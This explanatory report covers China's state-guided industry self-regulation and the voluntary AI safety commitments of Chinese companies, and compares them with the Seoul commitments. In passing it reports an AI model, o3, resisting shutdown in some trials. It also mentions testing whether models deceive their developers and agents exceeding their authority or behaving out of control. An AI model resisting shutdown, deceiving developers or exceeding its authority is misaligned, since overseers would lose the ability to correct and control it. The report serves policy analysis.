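# State-guided industry self-regulation in China and its lessons for frontier AI safety

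## What is state-guided self-regulation in China?

In state-guided self-regulation, companies adopt rules or promises in their own name through a body that a government ministry founded, sponsors or directs. Chinese industries from websites to food have used it for more than two decades, and AI is a recent addition. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under what *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls a "state-backed" alliance. The value of these commitments depends partly on how the Chinese state builds, supervises and uses such alliances. Most of that system predates concerns about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

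### Between voluntary rules and law

Companies write and enforce their own rules at one end of the regulatory spectrum. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defines industry self-regulation as the voluntary adoption of guidelines, principles and oversight mechanisms without a direct legal mandate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, adds the condition that only reputation, contracts and pressure between companies enforce the commitments. Its examples include the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading Western AI developers, and the Responsible Scaling Policies in which individual companies state which safeguards they will add as their models grow more capable.

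Further along the spectrum, companies write rules because they expect a law if they don't. The government doesn't have to draft anything, but it must make the threat of legislation credible so that companies have a reason to write rules strict enough to avert it. The promises that American AI companies made to the White House in 2023 arguably belong near here, although *Beyond Training* classifies them as pure self-regulation. At the far end, the state writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes violations. China's filing system (备案), for example, requires generative AI services to register and pass a security assessment before they open to the public.

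The Chinese arrangement lies somewhere between threatened law and direct regulation, but that scale leaves out two of its distinctive features. First, a ministry often has a role inside the industry body, through a research institute that runs the secretariat or a sponsor's say over who leads, whereas a government that threatens a law stays outside and waits to see what the body produces. Second, pledges tend to supplement binding law rather than replace it. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in several jurisdictions, describes China's non-binding instruments as a complement to its binding rules and a way to align companies with state objectives.

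Self-regulation in China is sometimes barely voluntary. *Internet Operators in China Agree to Support Hu Jintao*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reports that China's broadcasting regulator announced in September 2005 that presenters would "voluntarily" obey ethical standards. The regulator had issued those standards itself nine months earlier.

### How the state builds and supervises an association

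By the end of 2024, China had over 100,000 industry associations and chambers of commerce, more than 800 of them national, according to *China's Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin.

Traditionally, each industry association answered to two authorities. The civil affairs department registered it, and a supervising unit (业务主管单位), usually the ministry or bureau in charge of the same industry, sponsored it and oversaw its work. An association could not register without a sponsor, so the supervising unit could prevent an industry from having an association at all. Officials also generally allowed only one association per industry in each place, which gave the sponsored association a monopoly.

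Retired officials ran some associations and behaved "more like semi-government regulators than organizers and leaders of industry", according to Shine's *China’s trade groups to get freer rein*. Some declining trades kept overstaffed associations, while some booming trades had none. Critics called the associations a "second government", a phrase Caixin was still reporting in 2026.

### What the separation reform changed

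In July 2015 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to "decouple" (脱钩) associations from government agencies. The plan covered nearly 70,000 associations, according to China Development Brief's *Plan to “decouple” industry associations and chambers of commerce*, and listed five things to separate: institutions, functions, finances, personnel, and, as a single category, Party-building and foreign affairs.

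The plan was specific about money and legal status. Associations would register as independent organisations and keep their own accounts instead of sharing them with a department, according to the State Council's *Separation of organizations and government departments* (2015). They would also lose their administrative functions, as USITO's *China Trade Associations to Detach From Government* noted. Serving officials could no longer hold association posts. At one institute that Xinhua Silk Road visited, some officials left and a few gave up their government jobs to stay.

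The ministries kept tight control of the process. The Japan Forum on International Relations (JFIR, 2021) describes three pilot rounds from November 2015 that covered 438 national associations. The supervising ministries drew up the lists of candidates and wrote the procedure for releasing each association. China Daily's *Decoupling reform* (2019) gives 422 national associations, plus 5,318 provincial ones. The national figures may differ because they cover different stages. In June 2019, ten central bodies extended the reform to all associations.

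Agencies were more reluctant to give up functions than bookkeeping. Wenzhou, a city of private manufacturers, had tried transferring functions to industry associations before the national plan. In 2013 its shoe and leather association asked to take over thirteen functions from nine government agencies. Only two agencies agreed at first, because handing over the work meant losing the budgets and posts attached to it. After more than ten rounds of talks, six agencies handed over eight functions.

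### What it left in place

The Ministry of Civil Affairs said at the outset that associations would remain under its control after decoupling and that it would keep checking their directors. The Party's hold on them also grew. Wang Yong, the State Councillor in charge of the reform, called Party-building its top priority in *扎实推进行业协会商会与行政机关脱钩改革* (2016). *From frame of steel to iron cage* (2022), a history of the Party's relations with social organisations, argues that the Party has gained power at the expense of both the state administration and social groups. On that reading, the reform moved political supervision from the ministry to the Party without loosening it much.

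Decoupling is also unfinished. The Changzhou Civil Affairs Bureau (2025) counted 629 associations in Changzhou, a city in eastern China. Of these, 334 (53 percent) had decoupled, 254 (40 percent) remained under dual management, and 41 had registered directly without a sponsor. Dual management was therefore still in use there ten years after the plan, though one city is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

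The latest national instructions also combine separation from government with continued oversight. The general offices of the Party Central Committee and the State Council dated them 1 November 2025 and released them in April 2026; the full text is in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026). The instructions call for further separation of money, staff and functions. They also direct Party departments to vet candidates for association leadership on political grounds, and they leave any association that has not decoupled under its supervising unit. They require more frequent inspections of associations that manage public affairs on the government's behalf.

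AI self-regulation has remained tied to a ministry. The alliance behind the 2024 commitments has its secretariat inside a research institute of the industry ministry.

### The tools

The most common tool is the self-discipline pact (自律公约), a document in which companies promise to behave in stated ways, usually with no legal penalty for a breach. Associations can impose only modest sanctions on members that break their rules. The 2025 instructions list three: a notice to the membership, suspension and expulsion.

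Group standards (团体标准) are technical standards that an association writes and issues in its own name. Chinese law has recognised them since 2018. Adoption is voluntary, but companies can later come under pressure to comply if a regulator cites a standard, a buyer requires it in a tender or a laboratory certifies products against it. State institutes such as the China Electronics Standardization Institute also publish voluntary AI standards, so a company may face several overlapping standards on the same subject.

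A model contract is a set of recommended terms between members and their customers or suppliers. It can constrain members more than a pact does, because a court can enforce its clauses once two parties sign it. A blacklist is a list of names that the association circulates so that members refuse to deal with anyone on it. China's performing-arts association has done this with livestream hosts. A disclosure platform is a website where members post information about themselves in a common format. This makes companies easier to compare, but nobody has necessarily checked the entries.

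### An early example: the 2002 internet pledge

The Internet Society of China is an industry body backed by several government departments, including the predecessor of today's industry ministry. In 2002 it launched a pact for websites and internet providers. More than a hundred organisations soon signed, including Baidu, Sina, Sohu and Peking University. Yahoo signed the same year, and by 2006 the pact had more than 3,000 signatories.

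The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) has 31 articles. Signatories promised to compete fairly, keep users' information confidential and respect intellectual property. The most specific promises concern content. Websites promised not to publish material that might "jeopardize state security and disrupt social stability", to monitor what their users posted and to remove anything harmful promptly. Companies that sold internet access promised to inspect domestic and foreign sites and block those that spread such material. Much of this restated existing duties. In Article 6, signatories promised to observe state laws, regulations and policies on the internet, and in Article 9, to follow the state's rules on information services.

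The society enforced the pledge itself. Any member could report another, and the society would investigate and tell the other members what it found. If the breach had done damage, the society could circulate a notice among members or cancel the offender's membership. There were no fines, and a member could leave by giving notice. In the Chinese text, members who thought the society was enforcing the pledge unfairly could complain to its supervising department (主管部门), so the government had final authority within this system of self-discipline.

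Yahoo's case shows why it is hard to tell whether the pledge changed anything. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese authorities information about an email that the journalist Shi Tao had sent abroad, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo had promised both to protect users' information and to obey the state, and it obeyed the state when the two promises conflicted. But it was subject to Chinese law whether it signed or not. When a pledge repeats a legal duty, later compliance is almost no evidence that the pledge had an effect.

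### What each side gains

Associations are a convenient source of information for the state. The 2025 instructions call for them to compile industry statistics and give early warning of risks. Officials can also use a pact to try out wording before they commit to a law. The clearest AI example comes from *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AI industry alliance, led by staff of the industry ministry's institute, made recommendations and produced a self-discipline pledge. Singer says that these became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, a Chinese AI pledge is worth reading as a forecast of regulation. It is less clear that the pledge caused the rules, since people close to the government helped produce both and might have written much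 the same rules without it.

Companies get a channel to officials, early notice of upcoming policy and some say in it. Under the internet pledge, the society would inform members of laws and policies and convey their wishes to the government. The 2025 instructions likewise invite associations to take part in drafting laws and policies. Bringing competitors together also creates a risk of collusion, and Caixin mentions "price alliances" among the problems that the new instructions are meant to curb.

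Scholars disagree about how much say companies have. Wang Yong likened associations to a conveyor belt between the government's management of the economy and the daily running of firms. Kennedy's *The Business of Lobbying in China*, which draws on more than 300 interviews with executives, association staff and officials, found that companies had influenced national policy on taxes, technical standards and intellectual property. It also concluded that economic circumstances (ownership, firm size, industry concentration and technological sophistication) shaped how companies lobbied and what they got. Hua Wang (2023) disputes the idea that political institutions make little difference to lobbying, and points out that most research has looked at big businesses and national policy. This is compatible with Kennedy's findings. China's leading AI developers are large firms with advanced technology,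 so on Kennedy's account they should be unusually well placed to shape their own rules, though within limits that the Party sets.

### The bodies that recur

A handful of organisations come up again and again in Chinese AI governance, mostly under their initials.

- MIIT, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, both promotes and regulates Chinese industry, AI included.
- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under MIIT. It evaluates AI models, among much else, and runs the secretariat of the AIIA.
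- The AIIA, or Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, is the consortium that issued the December 2024 commitments. A group of institutions led by CAICT launched it in October 2017. In 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its 29 council vice-chairs. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) called it "pseudo-official". Its draft pledge of that year was softer than the internet pledge of 2002, with no article on investigations or penalties.
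- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the cyberspace regulator, polices online content and runs the filing system for generative AI. The border between it and the industry bodies is porous. A committee of the Internet Society of China set up a website in 2004 where the public could report illegal content, and in 2014 the regulator took it over.
- TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Its documents give companies and assessors the detailed tests behind the regulator's more general rules.
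- CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China in international talks. It tested no models itself, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

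Singer thinks MIIT's backing gives the AIIA's promises particular weight, because companies know that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. This is a stronger reason to expect companies to sign and to produce whatever the alliance asks to see than to expect them to run their laboratories differently.

### Real and paper compliance

Real compliance means that a company changes its conduct in the way a rule is meant to achieve, which reduces the risk. A company that complies only on paper produces the documents, certificates or test results the rule requires without changing its conduct.

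Two AI developers might both promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. One runs the tests early, finds a problem and holds the model back until its engineers have fixed it. The other sets the launch date first, runs a few easy tests in the last week and files the results. Both can publish a report with the same headings and the same reassuring conclusion. Outsiders can learn little from such a report because the second developer can produce it with very little effort.

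Evidence of compliance is more useful the harder it would be for a company that has changed nothing to produce it. Suppose half the companies in an industry really comply. All of them can produce the required certificate, but so can 95 percent of the others. A certificate should then raise the estimated chance that its holder really complies from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If an inspector passes 95 percent of the companies that really comply and only 20 percent of the rest, a pass should raise that chance to about 83 percent.

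Two kinds of evidence have that property. The first is outcomes, such as poisoning cases or pollution measured at the chimney, which are persuasive when the harm is frequent enough to count and easy to trace to a company, but of little use for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The second is verification by someone the company does not control. *Beyond Training* argues that an attestation, a formal statement that a system meets some standard, needs a trusted third party to give it meaning, and that pure self-regulation lacks one. The paper leaves open the possibility that an industry consortium could provide one by setting up accredited laboratories or bringing in independent auditors.

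State guidance could in principle supply verification too. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all members of CnAISDA, already evaluate models, although Singer and his co-authors caution that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. No AI company controls CAICT, so its tests could count as verification. But CAICT also runs the alliance to which many of the tested companies belong, and it reports to a ministry whose job includes helping those companies grow.

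## What have Chinese AI companies promised?

The December 2024 commitments consist of a preamble, six promises of a few sentences each and a list of signatories. The companies signed a text that CAICT, a ministry's research institute, had drafted and issued through the AIIA, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. CnAISDA released an expanded version in July 2025. In 2026 industry bodies added three pacts on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software for a user.

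### The six commitments of December 2024

In the first promise of the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies undertake to name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risk from development through to deployment. They also undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate precautions when they release a model as open source. Each company chooses its own baselines, which are minimum standards for its models. The text does not specify what the baselines must contain or what happens if a model falls short of them.

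A named team may not be enough. CAICT observes in its own report that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to one business department, though the work also involves research, IT and legal staff, and that a small department has trouble getting the rest of the company to act. The open-source clause also doesn't address the problem that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back or monitor what other people do with them. CAICT concedes that simple safeguards at the developer's end don't suit open-source models well, but the commitments don't specify alternatives.

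The second promise is to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, which means having specialists attack it in search of failures. For large models, companies will give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Companies hope to sell AI in those fields, and much of the concern is whether the product works. Reliability is a real problem. CAICT's tests found that language models made things up in more than 10 percent of their outputs, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30 percent. But the list doesn't cover whether a model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or deceive its own developers, so a company could keep the promise without testing for any of these.

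The third and fourth promises cover data and infrastructure. Companies will look for data poisoning (corrupted material planted in the training data), encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and stop models from revealing business secrets or users' files. They will also monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, hire or train people to try to break in, and keep an emergency plan that assigns responsibility. CAICT's report describes one security failure. When people ran DeepSeek's models with Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines, it left a network port open by default with no password, so strangers could reach the service. These promises are the most concrete parts of the document, but they are close to what any large internet company should be doing anyway.

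Fifth, companies promise to be transparent. They will disclose their safety measures, describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and warn the public of risks. They may put the warning in the model's documentation or in a service agreement, which few users read.

The sixth promise, to advance frontier safety research, is the closest the document comes to the dangers that worry frontier AI specialists. Companies promise to assess risks in new applications such as agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings with the public. The rest of the clause is about building AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

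The preamble puts the signatories under "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the document has no complaints procedure, penalties or deadlines. In that respect it is weaker than the 2002 internet pledge, under which members could report one another and the society could expel offenders.

### Who signed

The first seventeen signatories cover most of the Chinese industry:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, the last through its cloud business Volcano Engine;
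- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which made their names in image and speech recognition;
- Fourth Paradigm, which sells AI to businesses, and the security company 360;
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

(The English text lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu.) The start-up Moonshot was not among them, though in January 2025 Singer ranked its reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's.

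The latest available count is 22, from CAICT's January 2026 report. The report doesn't name the five newcomers. Eighteen companies published accounts of their safety practices in July 2025, according to the same report.

### The expanded text of July 2025

CnAISDA held a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented a new version there with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second research institute for the electronics industry. CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, 2025) contains the full text in Chinese and English.

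The first five promises are almost unchanged. The English version now has "security and safety" in many places where the earlier one had only "safety", but this is mainly a matter of translation, since the Chinese word 安全 means both. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English one describes it as a foundation for the trust of "the international community".

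In a new, seventh promise, companies say they will take part in international exchanges on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The same clause covers popular science, skills training and narrowing the gap in access to AI.

The sixth promise changed most. Companies now promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios (高危场景). The text doesn't list these scenarios, though biological and chemical weapons would be natural candidates. The English version no longer includes the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", and none of the seven promises in the Chinese version has an equivalent. The references to agents, robots, bias and discrimination are also gone.

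So the revision strengthened the language on people who misuse AI and removed the only language on AI that escapes its operators' control. CAICT announced the change as the addition of frontier-risk prevention and didn't mention a deletion. The deletion doesn't show that CAICT had lost interest in the subject. Its report six months later discusses an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and lists loss of control among the systemic problems that patching can't solve. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) points out that CnAISDA's founding document also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The people behind the Framework clearly knew about these risks but didn't write them into the promises meant for companies.

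### Was there a second round of signatures?

Elmgren and his co-authors treat the Framework as a second round of commitments and write that some key stakeholders, especially DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from it. If China's best-known AI developer had signed the first round in 2024 and declined the second seven months later, that would be a bad sign for the whole arrangement.

A reader commenting below the article called this account highly misleading. According to the reader, the "second round" was a plan for the AIIA's future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original commitments.

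The documents mostly support the reply about signatures. The 2024 text ends with a list of companies, but the 2025 text has none. The 2025 preamble names CnAISDA's members as the initiators, and the people who presented the text in Shanghai came from research institutes and a university. CAICT's January 2026 report counts signatories for the 2024 commitments but gives no number for the Framework. If no other company signed the Framework, DeepSeek's absence means little.

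"Work plan" isn't a good description, though, because the Framework consists of promises, which its preamble describes as a code of conduct, and doesn't set out tasks, dates or people in charge. It also came out under CnAISDA's name rather than the AIIA's. In its announcement, CAICT pledged to work with "the signing companies" (签署企业) on putting the Framework into practice, but this could mean the companies that signed in 2024 or companies that had signed the new text. A list of companies that endorsed the Framework in Shanghai would prove Elmgren and his colleagues right. Without one, the safest reading is that the institutes rewrote the promises and the companies remained bound by the 2024 version, if they were bound at all.

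### What the Seoul commitments add

Seven months before the AIIA's document, sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. CAICT counted twenty signatories by September 2025.

The Seoul promises centre on a safety framework, a published plan that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do about them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the main parts. Each company will explain how it measures the risks of its frontier models, including misuse by bad actors. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't,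 it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish the thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to assess risks before and during training and at deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

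The Chinese commitments are so similar to the Seoul commitments, including some identical phrases, that Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired them. Both sets include red-teaming, public information about a model's abilities and limits, and safety research. According to Singer, China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. For example, it published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 British summit.

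The two sets of commitments differ in what a company must do when a test goes badly. Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, and that its engineers can't remove the ability. A company that has kept its Seoul promises will already have published how much help it regards as intolerable, and it has promised not to release a model that exceeds that limit. A company that has signed only the Chinese commitments has promised to red-team the model, to have a baseline of some kind and to tell the public about risks. It hasn't promised to hold the model back, though it may well decide to. The 2025 wording on abuse in high-risk scenarios would bring it closer to such a promise, if that wording binds any company.

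The Seoul companies also set their own limits, which makes the contrast less stark. A developer can choose a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, or so vague that nobody can tell whether one has. But it must choose publicly and in advance. Outsiders can then criticise the threshold, compare it with a competitor's, and notice if the company quietly raises it just before a launch, none of which is possible with a private baseline.

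The Chinese texts go further on other subjects, with more detail on data and infrastructure and explicit mention of open-source releases, which matters in a country whose best-known models are open. Singer suggests that Beijing was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to reassure an industry that still remembered the pandemic-era regulatory crackdown, so red lines would have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but it is an inference about motive. CAICT doesn't object to red lines in principle. In its 2026 report, it advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's safety framework as an example.

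Zhipu has made both sets of promises. The other sixteen original signatories of the Chinese text could have added a promise to stop at a threshold in 2024, but did not do so that year.

### The agent pacts of 2026

In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies then turned their attention to agents, with three pacts between July and November.

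The Internet Society of China, the body behind the 2002 pledge, released the first, which covers personal data, on 13 July. The 31 initial signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said companies must control risks at every stage at which an agent collects, stores or processes personal data, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). The organisers wanted to fill a gap in agent-specific rules. However, China already has a Personal Information Protection Law, so it will be hard to attribute signatories' good behaviour to the pact.

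The second pact, on payments, is narrower and stricter. The Payment and Clearing Association of China issued it on 24 August under the guidance of the central bank, and it applies to members that handle accounts, transactions or clearing for payments made through agents. In addition to the existing duty to know their customers, members must explore ways to "know your agent". They must agree with each user on what the agent may do, verify that the user wants a transaction, and cap the amounts. Xinhua adds that users must be able to switch the service off easily, and that members may not use exclusive deals, forced bundling or subsidies to limit users' choice.

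The pact's most precise rule concerns new products. 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026) distinguishes three stages of agent payments. In the first, the agent only helps a person to pay. In the second, it pays by itself under conditions the user has set in advance, such as a price limit. In the third, it has much wider discretion. Before members offer the public a service of the second or third kind, they must notify the association and test that the service works, is secure and is ethically acceptable. They also need human support staff, monitoring and a way to roll the service back. Wang Pengbo, an analyst, told the newspaper that most existing services only assist with payment and that fully autonomous ones had yet to appear on a large scale. The association has therefore set its rule while it is still easy to follow, before much of the business exists.

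CAICT and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant Group, Xiaomi and ByteDance's Douyin launched the broadest of the three on 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It had twenty founding bodies, and a national federation of internet associations organised the drafting. The convention carries out an instruction in the May guidelines to strengthen industry self-discipline, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The eighteen founders that 快科技 names include several makers of phones or security software, but not DeepSeek or Zhipu.

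ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures:

1. systems for establishing trust between agents
2. shared infrastructure to connect them
3. interoperability
4. security
5. governance
6. users' rights
7. industrial use
8. wider access to the technology

About half of the convention is industrial policy. According to the passages quoted in 每经网's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026), the founders will develop common ways for agents to register, find one another and exchange tasks, and will build agents into existing production systems to raise efficiency. CAICT's vice-president Ao Li said that month that connecting agents across companies was still in technical trials. The international side of the project is also official policy. In July the cyberspace regulator had proposed a global initiative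 on trust and interoperability between agents, described in CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The convention came out at a forum with almost the same name as that initiative.

The security measure returns to loss of control, an idea similar to the "uncontrollable elements" that had disappeared from the general commitments sixteen months earlier. Signatories promise to improve their systems for assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents as they run, restricting what they do and cutting them off when something goes wrong. They also promise to share information about risks and deal with them jointly. The aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or even behaving out of control (行为失控), according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

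The convention's wording is soft, with companies promising to "strive to" (努力) ensure that the models, plug-ins and skills their agents use come from reliable sources. In the same article, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun described the company's practice in much firmer terms: staff can monitor, interrupt or halt an agent at any point, the system blocks high-risk operations automatically, and every use of data or tools leaves a record. An auditor could check each of those claims. The convention Tencent signed is vaguer, perhaps because twenty organisations had to agree on the text.

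### Which promises could a company break?

A promise is specific enough to break if someone can say in advance what fact would show a breach. Many of the clauses fail this test. For example, nobody can say when a company has stopped "vigorously" advancing safety research or failed to keep lowering the cost of connecting agents. The following promises are more specific.

| Promise | Where it appears | What would break it | Who could tell |
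|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person responsible for AI safety | Chinese commitments, 2024 and 2025 | There is no such person | Staff, or anyone if the company publishes the name |
| Red-team a model before each release or update | Chinese commitments, 2024 and 2025 | A release without a test | Staff, or an auditor with access to the records |
| Encrypt operational data | Chinese commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Unencrypted data | An auditor, or the public after a leak |
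| Describe a model's abilities and limits | Chinese commitments, 2024 and 2025 | A release without this information | Anyone |
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Seoul, 2024 | No framework by February 2025 | Anyone |
| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold | Seoul, 2024 | A release above the threshold | Outsiders, if thresholds and test results are public |
| Notify the association before launching an agent that pays by itself | Payments pact, August 2026 | A launch without notice | The association |
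| Leave the user in final control of an agent | Wuzhen convention, November 2026 | An agent that its user can't overrule | Users |

The last entry comes from a summary of the convention in China.com's *《智能体发展自律公约》发布 促进行业规范与发展* (2026), which also mentions users' rights to information and choice. "Final control" needs a definition to be of much use, because a user can control little once an agent has sent money or deleted files.

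These promises are easy to break, which is a modest virtue, but several are also easy to keep on paper. For example, any company can give an existing manager the title of safety lead. The red-teaming promise matters much more for frontier AI, but it sets no minimum, so a company could satisfy it with a few easy tests. Comparing companies' results wouldn't help much, because the industry hasn't agreed on test methods, data sets or measures, which CAICT's report criticizes.

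Only the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model could require a company to give up something it had already spent heavily to build. The payments pact requires a smaller sacrifice, but it has a practical advantage over both sets of general commitments. It ties a duty to the public launch of a service, which is hard to hide, and specifies which body must be told first. The AIIA could do the same by adding one sentence asking signatories to send it their red-team results before they release a model.

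## What makes a Chinese AI company keep a voluntary promise?

The AIIA can't fine a company for releasing a model without red-teaming, and its commitments don't provide for expelling the company either. Any pressure to keep the promises has to come from outside the commitments. The company may expect the promise to become law, a binding rule may already cover the same conduct, or the company may want something from the state that a bad reputation would put at risk.

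Each pressure's strength depends on how likely someone with power over the company is to learn of a breach, and on what that person can take away. Suppose that thorough tests for dangerous abilities cost 5 million yuan per model, and that an angry regulator could cost the company 100 million yuan in lost business. Skipping the tests saves money on average unless the chance of discovery is above 5 percent. Discovery is nearly certain if a chatbot insults the Party leadership in front of millions of users, but the chance may well be below 5 percent if a company skips a red-team exercise that no outsider would have seen.

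### Do pledges become law?

The belief that AIIA pledges foreshadow regulation rests mostly on one episode, which *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) reconstructs. In early 2019, the cyberspace regulator asked the AIIA to set up a committee on AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

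The committee first worked on recommendation algorithms, which select the posts or news items each user sees. It drafted a self-discipline pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and spread a healthy online culture. It also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 the AIIA was using them to certify news recommendation systems as trustworthy. The committee's work on deepfakes was at an earlier stage. It asked companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes, and began drafting ways to evaluate the detectors.

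Binding rules came soon afterwards. The regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. It gave users the right to switch recommendations off and required platforms to spread "positive energy", and both provisions resemble promises in the committee's pledge. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023.

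But most of the main provisions have another likely source, and some of those sources are older than the pledge.

| Provision in the binding rules | Likely source, from Sheehan's account |
|---|---|
| Platforms must promote approved values | State media attacks on ByteDance's news app Toutiao from 2016; content rules of December 2019 |
| Users can switch recommendations off | The AIIA committee's pledge; the 2019 content rules also mention users' right to choose |
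| Providers must label synthetic media | Rules on online video and audio of November 2019 |
| Platforms must protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | A magazine exposé about delivery drivers in 2020, based on sociologists' research |
| Platforms may not use algorithms for unfair competition | The market regulator, which co-signed the final text |
| Providers must enter their algorithms in a registry | Scholars' proposals of 2020 and 2021, possibly modelled on New York City |

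The regulator also commissioned the committee's work because it was already worried about the subject, so the same concern led to both the pledge and the law. Sheehan concludes only that the committee let the regulator learn about the technology and try out ideas, and gave outsiders a preview of the rules. Singer's claim that the committee's recommendations became the foundation of the rules is stronger than this evidence supports. It could still be right, since most of the drafting was done in private and much of what outsiders know about the committee comes from a slide deck on the AIIA's website.

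The AIIA drafted a more general pledge in the same year. Under Article 5, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), signatories should make sure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid harm from losing control of it. The rules of 2021 and 2022 contain no comparable general duty. They require human intervention in recommendation systems, but its purpose is to make lists of trending topics conform to "mainstream value orientations". The promises that became law were the ones closest to the regulator's existing concern with online content.

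The 2024 commitments may fare better, because AI legislation could make part of the AIIA's transparency promise a legal duty. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

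Even so, the prospect of a law is a fairly weak reason to keep a promise now. A company that expects a legal duty in two years can save money by waiting until then, and Wang also promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies. But a company that wants to influence the law's text can't wait. Sheehan found that Chinese technology companies persuaded the regulator to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". A company that wants that kind of influence has good reason to sign pledges and send people to meetings, but it doesn't need to test its models any harder.

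### Filing a generative AI service

Filing, a five-step process, is the binding requirement that most directly affects the launch of a product. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, impose it on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public.

1. The company works out which procedure applies. A service built on the company's own model needs a national filing, while an app that simply calls a model already on the list needs only a registration with the local cyberspace office.
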